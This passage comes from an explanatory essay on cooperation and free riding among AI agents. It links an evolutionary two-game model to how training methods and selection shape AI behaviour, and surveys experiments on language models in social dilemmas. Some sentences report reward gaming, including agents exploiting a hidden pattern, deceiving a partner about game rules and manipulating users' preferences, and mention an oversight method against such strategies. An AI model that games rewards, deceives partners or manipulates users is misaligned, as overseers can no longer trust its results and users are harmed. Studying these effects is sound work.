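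Selection can favour cooperators partly because it uses results from a longer period than the learners do. But cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every step, using only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward is likely to be 0, while a habitual defector's is −0.5. If one learner in a population of cooperators switches to defection, it earns 0.5 once and selection copies it. The copy also earns 0.5 once. After that, both earn −0.5, and copies of the cooperators can displace them.

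Two further experiments separated these explanations. In one, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm that maximised the sum of rewards over an interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer period explains the cooperation.

The other used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. There was no selection among learners, and γ was again 0. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Whenever it defected repeatedly, its rewards fell to −0.5 and lowered the estimate for defection, so the two estimates stayed close together. However, in a larger set that included those five, only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation. The agent always learned to defect unless the researchers gave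 it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated.

Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation in these tests as a failure because they wanted to know whether a developer can stop a system from changing its own future inputs. In a simulated news service, for example, a recommender can improve its accuracy by changing what its users like. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster but also changed users' interests more. Task gating carries a similar risk, because a gate can reward cooperation only if training gives the system some incentive to influence which tasks it gets, and that incentive could also lead it to influence them in ways the developer doesn't want.

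Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so the learner that cooperated gains nothing over its rivals. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, except in populations of ten with selection at every step, where cooperation still reached up to 20 percent. It did not work well in the news simulation. For task gating, the result suggests that the second task must go to the agent that qualified for it. If the developer gives the library place to another agent competing for selection, the agent that writes the tests helps a rival.

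Later work turned short-sighted training into a safety method for language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) train an agent only on its immediate reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be later. They prove that the method removes the incentive to set up future rewards, and in three test environments it prevented undesirable multi-step strategies that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. They warn that a model may still pursue such strategies for reasons other than this training.

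A gate would give an agent trained this way no reason to write tests. The overseer could give it a reason by adding more than 0.82 to the reward for writing them, but the agent would then be responding to the overseer's approval, whether or not the library ever opened. If a developer trained many such agents and kept copying those with the best long-run results, Krueger and colleagues' findings suggest that the incentive to seek later rewards could return.

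### Selecting among versions of a model

Selection among model versions is the part of AI development closest to Salahshour's model. When a developer copies a version that writes tests and then does well in the library, the copy has both behaviours, so no learning algorithm has to connect the library's value to the decision to write tests.

The answer then depends on which results the developer counts. The table compares a lone full cooperator at r2 = 3.8 with defectors in other groups, where nobody contributes, and gives the value of r2 above which the cooperator would beat them. The nine defectors in the cooperator's own group each get 0.18 from its contribution to the first task, so the cooperator would need r2 above 2 to beat them on both tasks combined.

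| Tasks in the score | Full cooperator | Defectors in other groups | r2 must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | −0.82 | 0 | No value is enough |
| Both | 1.98 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Second only | 2.80 | 0 | 1 |

Krueger and colleagues selected learners on the reward from the last step of each interval. A developer who did the same after the library project would use the last row, where writing tests appears to carry no penalty. Nearly every version would end up writing tests, since a version that stayed out could never score above one that entered and free rode. But versions that seek entry would still have the advantage in a full library, so the first task would succeed and the second would fail.

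A developer could also remove the benefit of the second task by comparing each version's score only with those of others that did the same task, to avoid penalizing versions given hard assignments. A lone test-writer would then be below average on the first task and exactly average on the second, where there is no other version to compare it with. It would lose to the defectors for the same reason it loses under GRPO with separate scoring.

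Unlike Salahshour's rule, selection by rank also ignores the size of a lead. In population-based training with ten learners and a 20 percent replacement rate, the best learner gets one extra copy whether it leads by 1.98 or by 0.01. Small advantages can therefore spread quickly if the scores are exact, but if the scores are noisy, the developer may copy a defector that was just lucky.

Selection is also slow compared with ordinary training. A company that chooses among five versions every few months applies far less selection than Krueger and colleagues did with 1,000 learners and frequent replacement. If each version's own training scores tasks separately, every update makes that version less likely to write tests. If all five stop writing tests before the first comparison, selection has no test-writing version to favor. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*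 (2026) similarly proves that, among learning agents that choose whom to play with, cooperation can emerge from a non-cooperative start only if the agents differ from one another. A developer who relied on selection would therefore have to compare versions early, or keep some whose training had not yet eliminated cooperation.

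## Do learning agents behave like an evolving population?

If a learning algorithm credits an agent with the rewards from both tasks, the agent's behaviour can change in much the same way as an evolving population. The probability that the agent chooses a strategy corresponds to that strategy's share of the population, and for some simple learning rules, the probability and the share follow the same equation. The algorithms that train language models follow a slower version of this equation. Language models trained on their individual rewards in social dilemmas have mostly learned to defect.

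### How learning can follow replicator dynamics

*Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) established the link for a learning rule from 1950s psychology. In a simple version of the rule, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. When an agent chooses a strategy and gets payoff u, it moves that strategy's probability towards 1 by a fraction θu of the remaining distance, where θ is a small step size. The other probabilities shrink in proportion.

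A strategy a with probability pa therefore gains θ·ua(1 − pa) when the agent chooses it, and loses θ·ub·pa when the agent chooses another strategy b. Averaged over the agent's choices, the change is

θ·pa(ua − ū),

where ū is the agent's average payoff. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities instead of population shares. Suppose one of the coding agents is equally likely to choose full cooperation (C1C2) or defection (D1), and the other nine all defect. At r1 = 1.8 and r2 = 3.8, the payoffs are 3.98 and 2.00, or 0.398 and 0.200 after dividing by ten to fit the scale. With θ = 0.1, the probability of full cooperation rises from 50 to about 50.5 percent on average.

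Individual updates are noisy, so learning agents match an evolving population exactly only in the limit of many tiny steps. The match also requires the algorithm to treat an agent's choices in both games as one strategy and to count the total payoff.

The closest parallel to Salahshour's population is a group of ten copies of one model. If each copy independently enters the second game with probability x, the number of entrants has the same distribution as in random groups of ten drawn from a large population in which a share x enters.

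Agents trained separately have their own probabilities, so some could write tests while others don't. At r2 = 3.8, however, no fixed division of roles would last, because more agents join a second game that has three or fewer members. A larger game fills with free riders, who then do better by staying out.

### Policy gradients are slow to revive rare behaviour

GRPO and similar algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The model computes a number, called a logit, for each option, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared this kind of learning with replicator dynamics. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's logit changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The plain policy gradient multiplies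 that rate by the strategy's current probability, so a rare strategy grows slowly even when it is much better than the others.

The table shows how long full cooperation would take to reach a probability of 50 percent if its advantage over defection stayed at 1.98. The times follow from the equations of Hennes and colleagues, and both columns use the same learning rate.

| Starting probability | Replicator dynamics | Plain policy gradient |
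|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 256 |

Agents that had almost stopped writing tests would therefore respond slowly if the developer made the library more valuable. GRPO offsets part of this delay because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the scores of rare successes.

Hennes and colleagues removed the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural gradient ascent, which measures steps by how much they change the probabilities, also recovers the replicator equation. The modified algorithm responds faster, but *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) showed that its updates vary more when it learns from sampled actions, as language-model training does.

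### What takes the place of mutation

An agent cannot learn from a strategy that it never tries. In Salahshour's model, mutation keeps every strategy available, while in learning agents this is the job of exploration. One common form of Q-learning chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a setting called the temperature. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) gives the equation for how the probability xi of action i changes:

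(dxi/dt)/xi = ri − r̄ + T·Σj xj ln(xj/xi),

where ri is the action's expected reward and r̄ is the average. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) identifies the first part with selection and the last term with mutation.

Unlike Salahshour's mutation, which occurs at a fixed rate, this term pushes the agent toward an action more strongly as that action becomes rarer. If writing tests lowers the reward by 0.82 and brings nothing in return, the agent still writes them about 0.03 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and about 16 percent of the time at 0.5.

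Developers of language models often add a bonus for varied choices, or a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty works like mutation towards the original model's behaviour. Suppose the original model contributes to a full library 90 percent of the time, and contributing lowers its reward by 0.62. With a penalty of weight λ, training settles at odds of contributing of 9·e^(−0.62/λ). The model still contributes more than half the time if λ is above about 0.28, but less than 2 percent of the time if λ is 0.1.

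Neither method fully replaces mutation. When Salahshour's players stay out of the second game, mutation gradually makes half of them willing to contribute there. An AI agent that stays out gets no practice in the second task, so it mostly keeps the habit it had when it left. If that habit was free riding, cooperation would take longer to restart than it does in the evolutionary model.

### Would test-writing rise and fall in cycles?

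For ten identical copies, let x be the probability of contributing to the first game and y the probability that an entrant contributes to the second. With c = 1, Salahshour's payoffs give these replicator equations:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(r2 − 1)y − (1 − r1/g)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[r2(1 − (1 − x)^g)/(gx) − 1]

Entry grows when enough entrants contribute, and contributing grows when few copies enter. The first bracket depends only on y and the second only on x, so the two variables move in closed loops around the balance point, with swings that neither grow nor shrink. This holds whenever r2 is between the entry threshold and the group size.

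Large steps overshoot and widen the swings, while mutation or exploration narrows them. Each of Salahshour's generations is a large step. At r2 = 3.8, for example, a strategy with a payoff 1 above average grows by about 38 percent per generation. With these steps and the higher mutation rate, the equations predict that the swings grow at r2 = 3.8 and shrink at r2 = 2 and 8.8, which agrees with Salahshour's results.

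If the agent makes the two choices separately, a plain policy gradient multiplies the first equation by x(1 − x) and the second by x·y(1 − y). The second factor has an extra x because the agent practises the second choice only when it enters. These factors change the speed and shape of the loops, but the loops stay closed, so policy-gradient learners could cycle. But even a little exploration makes the swings die away if the updates are small. For Q-learning at r2 = 3.8 and a temperature of 0.01, the swings would halve about every six or seven cycles. They would grow instead if each update raised a strategy's share by more than about 6 percent for each unit of payoff advantage.

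Growing swings could also stop, because training rarely revives test-writing once it has almost disappeared. A developer might then see test-writing rise only once before it collapses.

The direct evidence for cycles comes from simpler games. Hennes and colleagues calculated the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors and found that both replicator dynamics and the policy gradient circled the equilibrium. In a version with unequal payoffs, the policy's average over time approached the equilibrium under replicator dynamics but not under the policy gradient. So even if a policy-gradient learner cycled in a reward dilemma, its average behaviour might differ from the balance point. When Hennes and colleagues trained neural networks on small card games, they added a form of exploration to make the policies settle.

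### When every agent is a copy of one model

Agents that share the same parameters still have an incentive to free ride. When ten copies of a model all take part in the library project, each unit a copy contributes lowers its own payoff by 1 − r2/g, or 0.62 at r2 = 3.8 and g = 10.

With individual training rewards, the algorithm pairs each copy's choice with that copy's own score. A contribution also raises the scores of the nine other copies by 0.38 each, but the algorithm credits those gains to those copies' own choices. Each update therefore makes all the copies less likely to contribute, even though each would gain 2.8 if they all switched from never to always contributing.

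If every copy instead gets the group's total as its training reward, a contribution subtracts 1 from that total and adds r2, so the dilemma disappears whenever the enhancement factor is above 1.

| Training reward for each copy | Effect of contributing on that reward | At r2 = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | r2/g − 1 | −0.62 |
| The group's average payoff | (r2 − 1)/g | +0.28 |
| The group's total payoff | r2 − 1 | +2.80 |

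By the same arithmetic, each contribution to the first game adds 0.8 to the group's total when r1 = 1.8. Writing tests is then worthwhile even without the library, so the developer doesn't need a gate.

Learning also depends on which scores the algorithm compares. A free rider always scores 1 more than a contributor in the same game, so comparing individual scores within one game would discourage contributing even if r2 exceeded the group size. With a team reward, all copies in a game get the same score, so comparing them can't show whether contributing helped. The developer has to compare results from different games, where the choices of the other nine copies add noise. If each of them contributes half the time, their choices typically move the total about 4.2 from its average, more than the 2.8 that one contribution adds.

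A team reward can also lead a model to improve the team's result without contributing. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) created a game in which each agent can pay to discover a hazard and warn another agent. Automatic rewriting of the instructions, guided by the team's average score, raised team success for the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which agents paid for the information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The model had learned a pattern that revealed the hazard. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

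Cooperation learned from a team reward may not carry over to other games either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model trained on collective rewards, then tested in games it had not trained on. In a public goods game, the model's contributions peaked at training step 100, collapsed at step 150 and partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. The rise and fall resembles part of a cycle, but the model was not learning from that game's payoffs.

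### What training does to language models in social dilemmas

The most direct evidence on shared parameters comes from Piche and colleagues, who trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played ten-round games against itself, and each player learned from its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a reward of 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. The researchers called the actions A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

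All the models' average rewards started above the level for mutual defection and then fell towards it. The models also became greedy in two bargaining games. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. The winning hand in rock-paper-scissors determines who values the coins more, and each player knows only its own hand. The players exchange messages, and then each decides how many coins to claim. They do best jointly if they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, which averages 50 per player per round. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5. The trained models reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins.

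The researchers also tried two alternatives. One trained each player on the sum of both players' rewards. The other used Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that adds a term to each player's update. This term reinforces actions that benefit the player's partner when recent rounds have gone better than expected for the player, and discourages those actions when recent rounds have gone worse. The player can then learn to return cooperation and punish greed. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen 2.5 7B, over eight training runs.

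| First player's training | Second player's training | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

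The summed reward produced almost perfect cooperation, as the calculation for shared parameters predicts, but the agents were easy to exploit. A developer could use this reward safely only if all the agents in a task had the same training. Advantage Alignment produced a smaller joint gain but protected agents against greedy partners. When the researchers froze agents trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new agent against them, the new agent learned to cooperate. A new agent given the same training against the larger model GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which.

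Two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to apply the method to another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. The method also requires access to every player's training rewards, which a developer has only when training all the players together.

These results partly support the correspondence with replicator dynamics, which predicts that individual rewards will drive out cooperation when defecting is always better in the short run. They do not test the cycles, which need a second game whose value rises as fewer agents enter.

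### Training against varied partners

Agents trained on individual rewards can learn to cooperate if they train against a wide enough range of partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small neural networks rather than language models in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and its partner lost 1.

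Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple program. The program cooperated with five randomly set probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners did not know which kind of partner they had. Under two different learning algorithms, they came to cooperate with each other on average over ten runs. They ended up defecting if they trained only against other learners or if the researchers told them who their partner was.

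Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, which they tested separately. An agent that meets many unfamiliar partners learns to work out a partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. A second agent can exploit this by, in effect, training the first to accept an unequal share. When two such exploiters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and learning strengthens the change. In tests of this last step, some runs under one of the two algorithms later returned to defection.

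Varied opponents alone do not seem to be enough to produce cooperation. Piche and colleagues had their models play earlier versions of themselves, but every run without Advantage Alignment's extra term still ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of a model may be too similar, whereas the random programs included some that rewarded cooperation and others that did not. The two experiments also differed in game length and type of agent, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

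Both successful methods depend on meeting the same partner repeatedly, which Salahshour's entrants never do. Nor can entrants use records from the first game to distinguish between partners, because everyone who entered had contributed. To use either method, a developer would have to make the second task last several rounds and let the agents see what the others did.

### Free riding without further training

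Some language models free ride before any training in the game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested this with groups of seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined either an institution where members could reward and punish one another or one where they could not. The agent then chose how much to contribute to that institution's pot, which had an enhancement factor of 1.6. The instructions did not tell the agents what to aim for.

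| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last four rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, but longer reasoning did not steadily increase free riding. With medium reasoning, o3-mini never free rode and contributed more than with low reasoning. With high reasoning, its average contribution rose further, to 12.6 tokens, but it free rode 30 percent of the time. The figures for high reasoning and for o1-preview come from single runs.

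Results from newer models further weaken the link between reasoning and defection. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected in one-off dilemmas, and Gemini did so even with its reasoning turned off. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, but it still free rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game. However, the models were told to maximise their own points, so they defected partly because they were following instructions.

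Recent models also respond to their partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Some models hardly respond at all. In the public goods game of *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time, whether or not it had access to past rounds. The value of a second task would have little effect on such a model until training changed its behaviour.

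Malenfant's experiments come closest to testing whether current models respond to thresholds like those in the reward dilemma. In one version, the agent could take a local reward of 0.35 or give up k to help its partner. Helping left it better off only if its share of the team's reward was above 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped just below this threshold and always helped just above it, and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost identically. But Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 percent, although both understood the payoffs. In their explanations, they sometimes gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

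This willingness to help depended on the setting. When both agents chose freely and helping cost 0.15, Fable 5 helped 5.6 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol helped 98.9 percent of the time. A developer therefore could not predict from one task how many agents would cooperate at the start of another.

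## Does cooperation in the first task predict cooperation in the second?

A developer who admits agents to a second task only if they cooperated in the first assumes that they will cooperate again. Salahshour's model does not guarantee this, because a player's choices in the two games are separate traits that mutate independently. But when defectors also have a second game, selection makes the two choices match more often than they would by chance. For AI agents, the tasks are also linked in ways the model omits, since one neural network usually learns both and a capable agent may work out which behavior earns access to the second.

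### Measuring consistency

Salahshour measures how well the first choice predicts the second with

K = [P(C2|C1) + P(D2|D1) − P(D2|C1) − P(C2|D1)]/2,

where P(C2|C1) is the share of first-game cooperators who also cooperate in the second game, and the other terms follow the same pattern. (Salahshour writes it as γ; K avoids confusion with the discount factor.) K is 1 if every player makes the same choice in both games, −1 if every player switches, and 0 if the first choice gives no information about the second.

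Suppose 30 percent of a population plays C1C2, 10 percent C1D2, 20 percent D1C2 and 40 percent D1D2. Three quarters of the first-game cooperators cooperate again, and two thirds of the first-game defectors defect again. K is then (0.75 + 0.67 − 0.25 − 0.33)/2, or about 0.42.

The formula simplifies to P(C2|C1) − P(C2|D1), so K measures the difference between the two groups' cooperation rates, not how high either rate is. If 95 percent of first-game cooperators and 90 percent of first-game defectors contribute to a second game, K is 0.05. If the shares are 45 and 5 percent, K is 0.40, but a developer who wants agents that contribute would be much better off with the first population.

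A strict gate also prevents the developer from learning whether coding agents that wrote no tests would have contributed to the library, because they never reach it. To estimate K, the developer could send a random sample of these agents to a trial library under the same conditions as the agents that qualified. With 50 agents that wrote tests and 50 that didn't, and the shares in the example, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.18.

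### Why selection links the two choices

The link comes from the cost of entering the cooperators' game. Each unit contributed to a second game produces a net gain of r2 − 1 for its members, so the average gain is c(r2 − 1) times the share of members who contribute. First-game cooperators also give up c(1 − r1/g), which defectors keep. On average, cooperators therefore come out ahead of defectors by

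c(r2 − 1)K − c(1 − r1/g).

If K were zero, the two second games would be equally productive, and first-game cooperators would be behind by the full cost of entry. They would dwindle until only mutation kept any in the population. Ignoring mutation, a steady population that contains both types must have

K = (1 − r1/g)/(r2 − 1).

In a cycle, K moves above and below this value. The value is 1 at the entry threshold, where r2 = 2 − r1/g, and falls as r2 rises. This derivation agrees with Salahshour's numerical results, in which K was highest close to the threshold and its average over time was never negative at any combination of r1 and r2. In the cycle that Salahshour plotted, K itself never dropped below zero.

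Salahshour attributes the link to group size. Because entry is costly, the cooperators' game has fewer players, so contributing earns more there. At r1 = 2.8 and r2 = 5.6, a contributor in that game earns about 0.27 more than a free rider would. In the defectors' game, which is larger, contributors and free riders earn the same, so some free riders remain.

The table gives the balance points at r1 = 2.8 in groups of ten, calculated without mutation. The last two columns apply when defectors have their own second game.

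| r2 | Qualifiers who contribute if defectors have no second game | Qualifiers who contribute if defectors have one | Defectors who contribute to their own game | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 72% | 0% | 0.72 |
| 5.6 | 16% | 100% | 84% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 10% | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

K is lowest where qualifiers cooperate most reliably in the second game. At r2 = 8, nearly everyone contributes in the second game, so knowing that a player cooperated in the first hardly helps predict whether they will contribute.

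### Why a valuable second game attracts entry-seekers

The second column of the table shows the opposite trend. When defectors have no second game, a more valuable prize makes qualifiers less reliable.

The gate works like a uniform entrance fee, which keeps out players who expect to gain less than the fee. In a crowded second game, free riders gain more than contributors, so a fee high enough to deter free riders would deter contributors first. As r2 rises, more free riders therefore find the fee worth paying.

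A second game for defectors draws these free riders away. A player that intends to free ride can give up 0.72 to do so among cooperators, or do so among defectors for nothing. The second option is better as long as the defectors' game is nearly as productive, which is why C1D2 disappears at r2 = 5.6 while some D1D2 players survive. At r2 = 2, however, nobody contributes to the defectors' game, so there is nothing to free ride on and the game draws no free riders away from the cooperators.

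In the basic reward dilemma, cooperation in the first game can even predict less cooperation in the second. With r1 = 1.8 and r2 = 3.8, about 29 percent of the players who enter the second game contribute at the equilibrium. Close to half of those who don't enter would have contributed, because they never play the second game and selection therefore doesn't act on what they would do there. K is therefore around −0.2. An agent's record would still show that it contributed in the first game, but this would be poor evidence of what it would do in the second.

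Second-game cooperation also depends on how a developer raises first-game cooperation. In the earlier example with K at 0.42, if the developer replaced all the first-game defectors with copies of first-game cooperators, 75 percent of the population would contribute to the second game. If the developer instead changed only the defectors' first choice, everyone would qualify, but the second choices would stay the same and only 50 percent would contribute. The correlation exists because of which players survived, so it gives no reason to expect that making an agent cooperate in one game will make it cooperate in another.

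### When one network learns both tasks

That last conclusion can be false for a neural network. The network uses the same parameters in both tasks, so an update after one task can change its behaviour in the other. In a simplified network, the log-odds of contributing are a weighted sum of the task's features. An update that raises the log-odds by x in the first task raises them by ρx in the second, where ρ measures how much the two tasks' features overlap.

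Suppose training on the test suite raises an agent's chance of writing tests from 50 to 90 percent. If ρ is 0, its chance of contributing to the library stays at 50 percent, as in Salahshour's model. If ρ is 0.5, the chance rises to 75 percent. If ρ is −0.5, which could happen if the network had learned to treat the two tasks as opposites, the chance falls to 25 percent.

If carry-over were complete, every agent would make the same choice in both games, so the only strategies would be full cooperation and full defection, and there would be no entry-seekers. Everyone in the second game would contribute, and at r1 = 1.8 and r2 = 3.8 a full cooperator would earn 1.98 more than a defector, whatever the proportions of the two. The cycles in Salahshour's model depend on players being able to cooperate in one game and defect in the other.

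The result is weaker if the agent has the same probability of contributing in each task but makes each decision independently. With the same payoffs, an agent learning from its combined reward in groups of ten similar agents would move towards full cooperation only if its initial probability of contributing were above about 26 percent. Below that, too few of the other entrants contribute to make entry worthwhile.

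Training also tends to undo carry-over when the two tasks reward different behaviour. If the combined reward favours writing tests and the library favours free riding, the updates push the two log-odds apart. In the simplified network, the gap grows at 1 − ρ times the speed it would with no overlap. With a ρ of 0.9, entry-seeking would still develop, but it would take about ten times as long. A developer who checked the agents early in training might therefore conclude that cooperation had generalised, when the network had not yet learned to separate the tasks.

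Among copies of one model, cooperation in the first task may not predict cooperation in the second. Suppose each copy writes tests 90 percent of the time and contributes to the library 90 percent of the time, and makes the two choices independently. K among the copies is then zero. A copy that wrote no tests is as likely to contribute to the library as one that did, so the gate excludes a tenth of the copies without raising the contribution rate among the rest. The gate can sort copies only if something carries over within the episode, for example if a record of what the copy did in the first task is still in its prompt when it starts the second.

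### Evidence from training on other behaviour

Experiments on language models confirm that training can change behaviour that the reward does not mention. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off a model's answers, the equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where T is the average level of the trait, s is the amount of it in a given answer, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in the answers that training makes more likely, whether or not it helped to earn the reward.

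Applied to Salahshour's players, the equation shows that K also measures how much second-game cooperation changes when selection acts only on the first choice. Each percentage-point increase in first-game cooperation then raises second-game cooperation by K points. In the example where K is 0.42, raising first-game cooperation from 40 to 50 percent would raise second-game cooperation from 50 to about 54 percent.

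Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. Its training reward depended only on whether its own answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the training condition. The team then measured how much wrong suggestions changed the model's answers to 512 other questions.

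Wrong suggestions had almost no effect at the end of training if suggestions had been right at most a quarter of the time during training. At 50 percent accuracy, one of three runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion, and two of three did at both 75 and 90 percent. Models trained without suggestions learned the arithmetic and got 99 percent of the questions right, so the task did not require following suggestions. The equation's estimate of the change differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 in every condition.

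The differences between runs are the most useful result for a developer with a gate. Models trained with the same settings and reward ended up with different habits. By analogy, one agent might learn to write tests because shared work is worth doing, and another because something in the prompt suggests that the developer wants tests. Both would look the same in the first task, but the second agent might contribute nothing to a library whose instructions contained no such hint. This is conjecture, since the experiment involved no other agents and nothing to share.

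The Price equation also describes changes between two versions of a model, but it does not predict later changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such methods to track a model's willingness to contribute to the library while training it on the test suite, rather than assuming that this willingness changes along with its test-writing.

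Good behaviour can generalise widely if developers train for it directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI study in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment tests. After 100 training steps, the open model GPT-OSS-20B improved in subject areas it had not been trained on and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to make the model misbehave by having it play a harmful character. Results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

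None of those traits was cooperation in a social dilemma, where an agent loses something by behaving well. The closest evidence remains *Avalon-M1*, whose contributions in an unfamiliar public goods game rose, collapsed and partly recovered during training on collective rewards elsewhere. Bad behaviour can spread as well. Soubki and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their training reward then misbehaved more broadly. If the library rewards free riding, agents could therefore carry that behaviour over and write fewer tests.

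### When agents carry lessons forward as text

Agents can also carry experience from one task to another through notes in their prompts, without any change to their parameters. Madmoun and Lahlou tested this with groups that combined four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3). In the target game, each agent received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, contributions were multiplied by 1.6, and an agent could spend one token to take three from another. The researchers compared four sequences, with about 30 groups for each.

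| Sequence | Games | Average payoff in the target game | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Target game only | 211.7 | – |
| Direct precursor | Short public goods game, then target game | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| Scrambled | All four games in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| Full | Two-player prisoner's dilemma, four-player version, short public goods game, target game | 153.6 | −27.4% |

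Payoffs varied enough between groups that the 6 percent difference could be chance. The two larger ones are unlikely to be.

Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the lessons, each two or three sentences long. The early dilemmas lasted only three rounds, and cooperation in them tended to break down by the end. One lesson was that players in such short games should defect from the start. A DeepSeek agent then applied this advice to the ten-round game, reasoning that "preemptive defection from Round 1 is the dominant strategy", although that game gave players time to respond and a way to punish free riders.

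Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism". They found it in 62 percent of the reasoning they classified from the full sequence, but in less than 5 percent when they replaced the lessons with bland advice, such as considering the options carefully.

Payoffs are an imperfect measure of cooperation because punishment also lowers them. An agent in a group where nobody contributed or punished would finish with 200 tokens. Contributions can only raise the group's average, because each token becomes 1.6, so an average of 153.6 means that punishment cost an average of at least 46 tokens per agent. Contributions fell fastest after the full sequence, but some of the 27.4 percent loss came from agents punishing one another. The paper also reports a cooperation rate of 0.0 percent with both the strategic and the bland lessons. That rate can't be the share of tokens contributed, because groups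 with the bland lessons averaged 251.1 tokens, which required agents to contribute at least 43 percent of what they had.

The control with bland advice can't show whether playing the earlier games would have changed a model that learns through parameter updates. The models' parameters never changed, and the lessons appear to have been the only way for one game to affect the next, so removing their strategic content left the agents with almost nothing from the earlier games. Parameter updates would also be harder to reverse than a note in a prompt, which a developer can delete.

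The order of the games is another limitation. Madmoun and Lahlou began with games in which defecting is the rational choice, and they acknowledge that starting with games that reward coordination, or using lessons written by people, might have worked better.

Task gating could produce learned pessimism in agents that keep notes. Suppose only four of ten coding agents write tests. Those four enter the library having noted that most agents free ride, although everyone they now work with has contributed. If they act on their notes, they will withhold effort from the group most likely to deserve it. The developer could reduce this risk by telling entrants how members are selected, but they would then know exactly how to get in.

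### Cooperating in order to get in

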